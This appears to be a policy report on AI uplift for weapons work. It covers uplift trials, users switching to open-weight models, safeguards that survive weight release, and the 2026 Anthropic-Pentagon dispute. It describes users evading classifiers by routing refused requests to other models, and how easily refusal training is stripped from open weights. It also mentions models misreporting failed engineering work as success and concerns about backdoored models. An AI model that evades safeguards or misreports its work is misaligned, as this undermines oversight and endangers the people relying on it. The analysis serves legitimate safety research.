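Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from the same period. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours allowed for some problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outperformed experts without it on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted.

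The factors of 4.16 and 1.42 aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different people, tasks and scores. But the difference is in the direction expected from the tacit-knowledge argument. Writing drone software is more like solving a problem on a computer than like growing cells, so the laboratory trial gives little reason to expect that AI would help only slightly with it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A strong capability score can therefore overstate uplift if users ignore good answers or ask poor questions. The safeguards did little to hinder the novices, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting dual-use information.

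Amazon's researchers also found that a model's good answers don't necessarily produce uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without a model that Amazon hadn't yet released. Experts rated the plans without knowing which involved AI. The study counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the rating scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan.

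The model's instruction earned an expert-level rating in 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon. But the improvement was material only for radiological weapons, which harm people with radiation without a nuclear explosion. Amazon changed the model and its filters before release, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

So a model can teach like an expert and still add little, perhaps because the internet already covers the subject or because the hard part is something the model doesn't teach. But the study has weaknesses. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. The people who revised their plans with AI also had an extra day, and no comparison group got an extra day without AI, so some of their improvement may have come from the additional time.

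### The missing evidence on conventional weapons

No uplift trial on conventional weapons appears to have been published. Gupta and colleagues compare their work with ten earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, nearly all of which cover only biology. The biology evidence is itself thin, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises existing evaluations, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples and missing control conditions.

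The closest engineering experiment is Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, were randomly divided into two teams and asked to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. Only that team made substantial progress towards a robot that could fetch a ball without human control. This suggests that AI is useful in engineering, but each condition had only one team, so one talented programmer could account for the whole difference.

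In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reran the experiment with a newer model working alone. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot about 20 times faster than the best team of 2025, which had used Opus 4.1. The robot still failed to fetch the ball. The rerun tested what the model could do by itself, so it can't show how much people would gain from using it. But it suggests that users may soon need much less programming skill to benefit from AI, and that making a machine work in the physical world remains difficult.

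The uplift trials also recruited people unlike those who work in most weapons programmes. Hong and colleagues accepted only people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. These criteria suit a study of the risk from a lone amateur planning a massacre. An armed group or a sanctioned state is more likely to employ people with some engineering training, who probably have the most to gain from AI help.

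### Scarce engineers or scarce materials?

People who think AI adds a great deal to weapons work usually point first to the shortage of expertise. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons why terrorist attacks fail, and that better access to information can overcome both. The article compares the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the far less deadly Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But it also says that the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and obtained enough material for a bomb weighing thousands of pounds. A chatbot could have explained what to buy but couldn't have supplied either.

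There is better evidence that armed groups want this help. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports interviews from 2025 and early 2026 in which former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram said they had begun using AI years earlier. Breaking Defense cites a study that found the group used AI to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. Fighters presumably wouldn't keep using a tool they found worthless, but they can't know what they would have achieved without it, and there is no comparison group to show this. The rocket developers in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers, but their test launch apparently failed.

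Sceptics reply that the fears exceed the evidence. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and reliable. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Cost and accessibility are weaker grounds for doubt than they used to be, because chatbots are now among the cheapest and most accessible tools. Reliability is a better one, because models often report success on engineering work that has failed.

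Part of the disagreement is about how much of a weapons project is software work. Suppose a project takes 24 months and AI makes the software work four times faster. If software takes half of the time, the project will take 15 months, with 3 for software and 12 for everything else. If software takes only a tenth, the project will still take about 22 months. Even an AI that wrote the software instantly would save the second project only about ten weeks.

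This calculation assumes that the group could have written the software eventually. A group with no software engineers might never have finished it, so AI could determine whether that group gets a guided weapon at all. The shortage of engineers therefore seems to better explain what limits small armed drone programmes, where most of the work is code. For nuclear weapons, materials and practical skill are still the main limits, and AI would mainly save time for a state that already has both. Anthropic, which warns about weapons software more strongly than most, also expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

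### The Belfer Center's predictions

Another way to test these views is to make predictions and see whether they come true. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Its authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper.

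Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the danger to come mainly from biological, chemical and cyber attacks, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already test. He also expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

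The prediction about models is useful but hard to refute. It rules out only a major attack that uses a closed model with good safeguards, and if a closed model were used in such an attack, most people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. Naming in advance which models count as well safeguarded could fix this.

The prediction about methods conflicts more clearly with Breaking Defense, which describes conventional attacks as the most likely danger. If AI first contributes to a major attack through guns, explosives or drones, Casper's list of dangers will have left out the method used. But the Belfer Center's paper is about cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so such an attack might not count against its nine predictions.

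Investigators would also have to decide whether AI had enabled the attack. A chatbot conversation on the attacker's phone would prove that the attacker used AI, but not that the attack would have failed or been smaller without it. The predictions could therefore improve preparedness for an attack, but they can't replace a measurement of uplift.

### A trial with a robot boat

Researchers can't ethically run a trial in which people build weapons, but they could have people build a harmless machine that requires similar work. One candidate is a small boat that autonomously collects water samples at ten points on a lake and returns. Building it involves specifying the design, buying parts, assembling the hull, writing software and testing outdoors, so it covers much of the production pipeline.

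Researchers would randomly assign teams to three groups, all with the internet and ordinary engineering software. The second group would also have a current AI model, and the third would instead have a human software engineer for a fixed number of hours. The third group would help test the claim that AI can replace scarce engineers. If the teams with AI did about as well as the teams with an engineer, that would directly support the claim.

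Within each group, half the teams would receive a finished boat that needed only software, and the other half would have to buy parts and build the boat within a budget. If AI helped the first half a great deal but the second hardly at all, materials and practical skill would be the main constraint, at least for this kind of machine. A similar gain in both halves would suggest that sceptics had overestimated that constraint.

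The teams should include people with some engineering training as well as beginners. Staff who didn't know which teams had used AI would score the boats on the lake. The researchers would publish their analysis plan beforehand and record how long each team took, what it spent and how many test runs failed.

The main practical problem would be the trial's size. If 20% of teams succeeded without AI and 40% with it, about 80 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 6.6% succeeded without AI, as in the laboratory trial, detecting a doubling would take more than 300 teams in each group. The researchers should therefore run a pilot to set the task's difficulty, and count the samples each boat collects instead of recording only success or failure. Comparing AI's effect on finished boats with its effect on self-built ones would take even more teams.

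The researchers could also have the AI model write the software alone for a simulated version of the boat. If simulator scores predicted results on the lake, cheap capability tests like Anthropic's would become much more informative about uplift. Models change quickly, so the researchers would need to repeat the trial with each major generation, using the same boats and scoring.

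## Do blocked users turn to other models?

Even if an AI model adds a great deal to a weapons programme, blocking a user's access removes only the model's advantage over the next best tool the user can get. One company's refusals and bans may only move the work elsewhere if another model is just as good and as easy to use, but they still reduce the harm, or at least delay it, if the alternatives are weaker or harder to run.

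### What blocked users have done

The clearest case of switching is the covert platform for virologists. Its developer described the customers as sensitive to Claude's blocks, and built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and warned the other AI companies affected. The developer returned within days, and the platform then began sending biology requests to more permissive models, while Claude helped edit documents from the continuing chikungunya research.

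The ban delayed the developer only briefly. The classifier seems to have had a more lasting effect, because the developer kept steering sensitive requests away from Claude even after regaining access. Anthropic doesn't report how good the other models were at virology, so it's unclear how much this reduced the help the virologists received. But the developer took some trouble to get back to Claude, which suggests that the alternatives were worse at some tasks.

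The bird flu researcher apparently stayed with Anthropic's models, which Anthropic judges gave mainly clerical help. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's weakest models, and moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 when Anthropic retired it. Better models were free to download by then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at about 152 on its general capability index and Haiku 4.5 at about 143. So people don't always move to the best substitute, although this researcher may have used other models that Anthropic couldn't see.

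Some users had made themselves partly independent of Claude before Anthropic banned them. The Chinese user who built software for suppressing air defences had connected it to a model the user ran on an internal network. The software and the model presumably still work, but the user kept returning to Claude to write the code, so the local model was probably worse at programming. The group in northern Yemen kept its offline simulation toolkit, which can test guidance code but can't write new versions of it.

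A consultant used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development but not the surveillance. A ban would likewise hinder a weapons project far more if it came early than if it came after the software worked.

These cases show that some users switch or return, but not how many. Anthropic can't see users who gave up after a refusal or who moved to another model and never came back.

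### How far open-weight models trail

Blocked users who switch to another closed model at least face that company's safeguards. Open-weight models are a harder problem, because determined users can still turn to the best one they can run, whatever a hosted service blocks.

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the score of each leading open-weight model on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The gap grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

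Other estimates are slightly larger. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports about 4.4 months, based on comparing the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag is longer for some specific skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. For hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

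None of these tests covers weapons. The closest evidence is Anthropic's drone simulation, where Kimi K3 did far worse than Opus 5 at reaching a vehicle, but the gap was much smaller at dropping a payload on a still target.

A model that trails the best one can still be good enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Flight software also has to meet a fixed standard, which doesn't require the best model. If a closed model reached that standard in September, an open-weight one might reach it around the new year. A block would then delay the project by a few months, which could matter a great deal in a war but hardly at all in a ten-year missile programme.

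Small groups would have difficulty running the largest models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and lists a server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, dozens of times what a gaming PC's graphics card holds.

But small models are improving too. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year of their release. Users can also rent access to a large open-weight model from a hosting company, often cheaply. AISI estimates that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

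### Who releases them, and who uses them for military work

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has published the weights of some of its Qwen models but offers others only as hosted services. In the United States, Amazon, Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models. Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted service.

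Lockheed Martin's use of Llama for simulation and training has Chinese counterparts. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the military's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted an early Llama model into a military chatbot called ChatBIT, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use at the time. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a Chinese state arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI.

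The Russian freelancers' drone software also included a small language model that would run on the drone and control when it attacked, observed or returned to base. Banning the freelancers from a hosted service could not disable that model.

These examples mostly concern training, planning or the weapon's own behaviour. There is little public evidence of an open-weight model helping to design a weapon, but this is only weakly reassuring because nobody outside a project can monitor a model on a private machine.

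### Which safeguards survive release

Publishing a model's weights permanently removes most of the developer's safeguards. AISI explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans only work if the developer controls access to the model. Refusal training stays in the model, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. In AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the safeguards were barely an obstacle to begin with.

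A hosting company can restore some of this protection, but only for its own customers.

| Safeguard | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Works if the host keeps the original version | Often easy to remove |
| Classifier | If the host installs one | No |
| Account review and bans | If the host carries them out | No |
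| Licence terms | The host can enforce them | Hard to enforce |
| Withdrawal of the model | The host can stop offering it | No |
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes, but the user can supply missing information |

Filtering the training data is the most promising of these safeguards for private copies, because a model can't provide information it never learned. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text.

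The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose developers had added safeguards after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool.

The experiment used small models, and filtering training data probably works better for biology than for engineering. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous, and the model will mainly lose some knowledge of virology. Flight control is dual-use, so a filter strict enough to prevent help with missile guidance would remove much of aerospace engineering.

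### Whether governments test open-weight models

In early August 2026, Axios reported that the White House had limited its voluntary testing framework to closed models. Officials told AI companies the same at a meeting that week, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they reached the frontier.

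The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is unclear whether the final version covers open-weight models. Even if it does, Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

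Governments can test such models without the framework. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive work.

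Testing a model before release is valuable because it is the developer's last chance to change its mind. But this test covered hacking, not weapons design, and Moonshot didn't need the testers' approval to publish. In 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recommended that the government collect evidence on open-weight models and require audits if appropriate.

A ban on open weights would go much further. Washington debated one in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Supporters of open weights have a strong case outside weapons work. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model on a phone that has no signal. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access, citing lower AI costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve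 access to open-weight AI models*). An American ban also wouldn't remove the Chinese models people have already downloaded.

### A hypothetical calculation

Suppose 100 equally capable users rely on one company's model for weapons work, and the company blocks them all. If 40 stop and 60 switch to a model half as useful, the group keeps 30% of the capability it got from the original model (60 × 0.5 = 30). If the substitute is just as useful, the group keeps 60%.

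Blocked users who regained access to the original model would weaken the block further. If 10 of the 40 who stopped did so instead, 40% of the capability would remain with the weaker substitute and 70% with the equally capable one.

Assuming that all users are equally capable probably overstates the block's benefit. People who give up after one refusal are likely to be less committed, and perhaps less skilled, than people who find another model. If the 60 who switch include nearly all the competent engineers, the block would remove much less than 40% of the danger, even before counting the substitute's help.

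The substitute's usefulness also changes over time. If open-weight models take about three months to catch up with the blocked model, the 30% would rise towards 60% by then. The closed models would have improved too, so the block would still deny users the newest capabilities.

We can't tell from benchmarks how useful a substitute model is for weapons work. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Llama 2 scored 39.9, about half of the 75.7 scored by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. A model with half the score might give an engineer nearly all the help they need, or no help at all.

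Researchers could measure usefulness directly with a randomised trial. For example, they could add a group using the best open-weight model to the robot-boat trial and compare its results with those of teams using a closed model or no AI.

To replace the 40 and the 60, AI companies would need to follow blocked accounts across services. They could count how many people banned for weapons work reappeared within an agreed period, such as 90 days, at the same company, another one or one that hosts open-weight models. An independent body could match the records so that the companies didn't have to exchange whole customer lists. This would still miss people who run models privately, though investigators could learn about some of them from recovered computers and interviews with former members of armed groups.

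The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 is an easier source of data on switching. Hosting companies could check whether use of open-weight models rose during the 18 days of export controls and fell again afterwards. The result would show how readily ordinary users replace a model they have lost. It wouldn't give the switching rate for weapons developers, because nearly all the affected users were doing lawful work and many could fall back on older Claude models.

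## Who should limit AI use in lawful weapons production?

A licensed manufacturer may lawfully design weapons, and its government can ask an AI company for a model that will help, so the manufacturer doesn't need to get around the company's safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether the model should refuse any of that work. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court in a closely related dispute over how the military uses AI, which also affected which models arms manufacturers can use for design.

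### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions so that the department, its contractors and its subcontractors could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible.

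Neither limit was about designing or manufacturing weapons. In a March statement from Anthropic, Amodei said the two exceptions were the company's only concerns and related to "high-level usage areas". Under the terms on offer, a missile engineer could apparently have used Claude to lighten a bracket or simulate a warhead casing. Software for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is a less clear case. Writing it is design work, but a ban on lethal autonomous warfare might cover it.

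### From the ultimatum to the courts

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it did not, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later observed that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to national security.

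Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

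These measures quickly affected weapons designers. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude, and the Pentagon extended the prohibition to its contracts with the defence industry. Engineers therefore lost a design tool because of a disagreement about autonomous weapons and surveillance, although their work involved neither.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case, section 3252, concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

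On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's other challenge by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). This case was under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. The majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts do disagree about free speech. The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

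As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic has been struck down, so a missile manufacturer could still use Claude on a civilian satellite. The appeals court did not require the Pentagon to examine each contractor's uses separately, so in work for the Pentagon, an engineer can be barred from using Claude for a parts list as well as for a targeting system.

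Michael said in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo (2026) reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

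### Why a supplier shouldn't have a veto

Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it and legislators can cut its budget. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable power over its usage policy. If a weapon is legal and the legislature has funded it, a few executives shouldn't be able to block its production by changing their company's usage policy. Amodei accepts much of this argument and has said that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies.

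The government also worried about depending on a supplier that might object at a critical moment. After the US raid that captured Venezuela's president in January, an Anthropic executive asked the defence software company Palantir about Claude's role. Anthropic called the inquiry routine. According to Fortune (2026), Michael responded by asking "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up" in the next operation. He also claimed that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. If so, the limit would have worked as a veto over operations, although Anthropic denies wanting any operational role.

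The concern that a model might refuse a request in mid-battle applies little to design work, where an engineer can switch to another tool and lose only an afternoon. The government has a better argument about continuity. A major weapons programme can last more than a decade, and an AI company may replace its models and rewrite its policy many times in that time. The appeals court made a similar point when it said that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The department needs new versions, and each one gives the supplier another chance to change what the model will do.

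### Why a supplier should be able to refuse

An AI company has studied its models' faults more closely than most customers have. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. Knowing this matters in engineering too, where a model's output often reports success when a part is wrong. A company that knows of this fault has good reason to insist that nobody use its model to write flight software that goes unchecked.

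A model's unreliability is a better argument for disclosure and testing than for a permanent ban. According to the California order, the Pentagon and cloud providers already test each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it. If the supplier tells them about known faults, they can check for those faults and decide whether they matter for a particular job. A limit based on unreliability should also end when the model becomes reliable.

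A company can also refuse for moral reasons, as an engineer can decline to work on weapons. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Other companies could still compete, so the Pentagon kept its ability to build drone swarms. A refusal is much closer to a veto when the customer has no alternative, and Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Buying from several suppliers helps both sides, because a company can then refuse without stopping the government's work.

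The company's case is most persuasive where the law sets no rules. "Any lawful use" restricts the government only as much as existing law does, and the rules on military AI barely cover its role in design. But AI companies haven't filled this gap either. They have negotiated over surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the known terms don't require anyone to record or check what a model contributes to a weapon's design.

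The appeals court's dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. She thought the 2018 law was never meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms. Before the designation, national security and business leaders had objected in an open letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, that such labels exist to keep out companies beholden to foreign adversaries. Companies that fear losing all their defence business may also be slower to report that a model is unsuitable for some weapons task.

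### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and later published part of the contract. Google followed in April. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. The table compares the public terms with those Anthropic sought.

| Supplier | Limits on use | Known limits on designing or making weapons | Control of safeguards |
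|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (its terms before the ban) | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | None that it insisted on | Contract only; no technical means of enforcement |
| OpenAI (published March 2026) | No domestic surveillance; no independently directing autonomous weapons, or taking other high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | None | OpenAI |
| Google (reported April 2026) | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | None reported | Google, which must adjust them if the government asks |
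| xAI (reported) | All lawful uses | None reported | Not public |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the company's contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is reasonable for technical safeguards, because OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own classifiers and keeps security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards give OpenAI more practical power to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic had, so it is harder to explain the ban on Anthropic only by a fear of guardrails.

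OpenAI's contractual limit on autonomous weapons is weaker than it first appears, because it applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes won't loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. They seem to have the better argument, at least about human control. The published clause requires testing under a dated version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it gives no date for the policies on human control.

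Google's contract is even looser. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* cites a report by The Information that Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so the public can't check whether it has any terms on design. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who tried to prevent the deal, described its limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

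### Different rules for the public and the Pentagon

Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid ordinary users from using their models to develop weapons, but they can serve defence customers under a different contract and, in Anthropic's case, with a different model. This can be consistent, because the companies know who the Pentagon is but usually have to guess an anonymous user's purpose.

The arrangement fails if the customer gets the wrong version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the standard commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Claude could presumably also have refused questions about explosives from an arms manufacturer that bought it through an ordinary business account.

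The special version also tells the company much less about what users are doing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what Anthropic could observe of Claude Gov, its model for national security users:

- Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts.
- The software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the system couldn't block anything.
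- Once the Pentagon or a contractor had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or switch it off.

The two limits were therefore promises, and Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the customer. The government first justified the ban partly by arguing that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be "poisoned".

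OpenAI can observe more through its cloud arrangement, but it might not notice a badly designed missile, because designing missiles crosses none of its limits and the contract gives it no reason to use its classifiers to look for mistakes. In addition, the agreement is with the Department of War, while the nuclear weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy and run OpenAI's models on their own classified computers.

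### Has the focus on CBRN weapons hidden military AI?

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that AI policy focused on the wrong weapons. Companies and governments had concentrated on the hypothetical risk that a chatbot might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets, where mistakes can kill civilians.

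The paper argued that the resulting policies had the same gap. Rules triggered by the computing power used in training, or by the release of a model's weights, do little about a military that uses an ordinary commercial model to analyse personal data. Commercial models also learn from public data that an enemy can tamper with, so connecting them to military systems creates new ways to attack those systems. The paper concluded that military AI and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

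Defenders of the CBRN focus can reply that a pandemic could kill far more people than a targeting error, so even a small chance of one deserves attention. They can add that companies have more control over what they tell anonymous users than over what an army does on a classified network. Both points are good reasons to work on CBRN weapons, but they don't justify neglecting everything else.

Events since 2024 have supported much of the paper's diagnosis. Anthropic, for example, announced classifiers for conventional weapons work only in September 2026, after it had found such projects on Claude. Military use has become a major public controversy, so it is no longer hidden. But governments have done the opposite of what the paper recommended. The Pentagon replaced one commercial model with several others. Michael says that users of Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing intelligence,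 prefer ChatGPT to Claude and find xAI's Grok faster than both.

The government has itself made part of the paper's security argument. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If the danger is serious enough to exclude one supplier's technology, it also counts against the models that would replace it.

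The paper is about using AI to find and select targets, and it barely covers using AI to build weapons. The 2026 dispute barely covered this either. A flawed guidance program can kill civilians just as a flawed target list can, but the argument has hardly extended to the engineers who write such programs.

### Legislators, inspectors general and public contract terms

Legislation could settle questions that neither a company nor a defence ministry should decide alone. It would bind every supplier equally, so a company with stricter standards wouldn't lose its contracts to a more permissive rival. It would also remain in force after a change of defence secretary. But Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI, and warned that contracts would remain open to loopholes without new laws. Any law on weapons design would have to be fairly general, since a list of forbidden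 tasks would soon be out of date. A duty to keep records and have people check safety-critical work should last longer.

Legislators can also supervise particular purchases. US law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees about the designation under section 3252, but his letters didn't describe the less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered, so the committees had little basis for judging the decision. Germany offers a stronger model. Its defence ministry has long had to submit purchases above €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee before signing, which gives legislators a say while they can still change the terms. Legislators need technical help to do this. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons reported hearing that even Britain's Ministry of Defence lacked capability in software and data.

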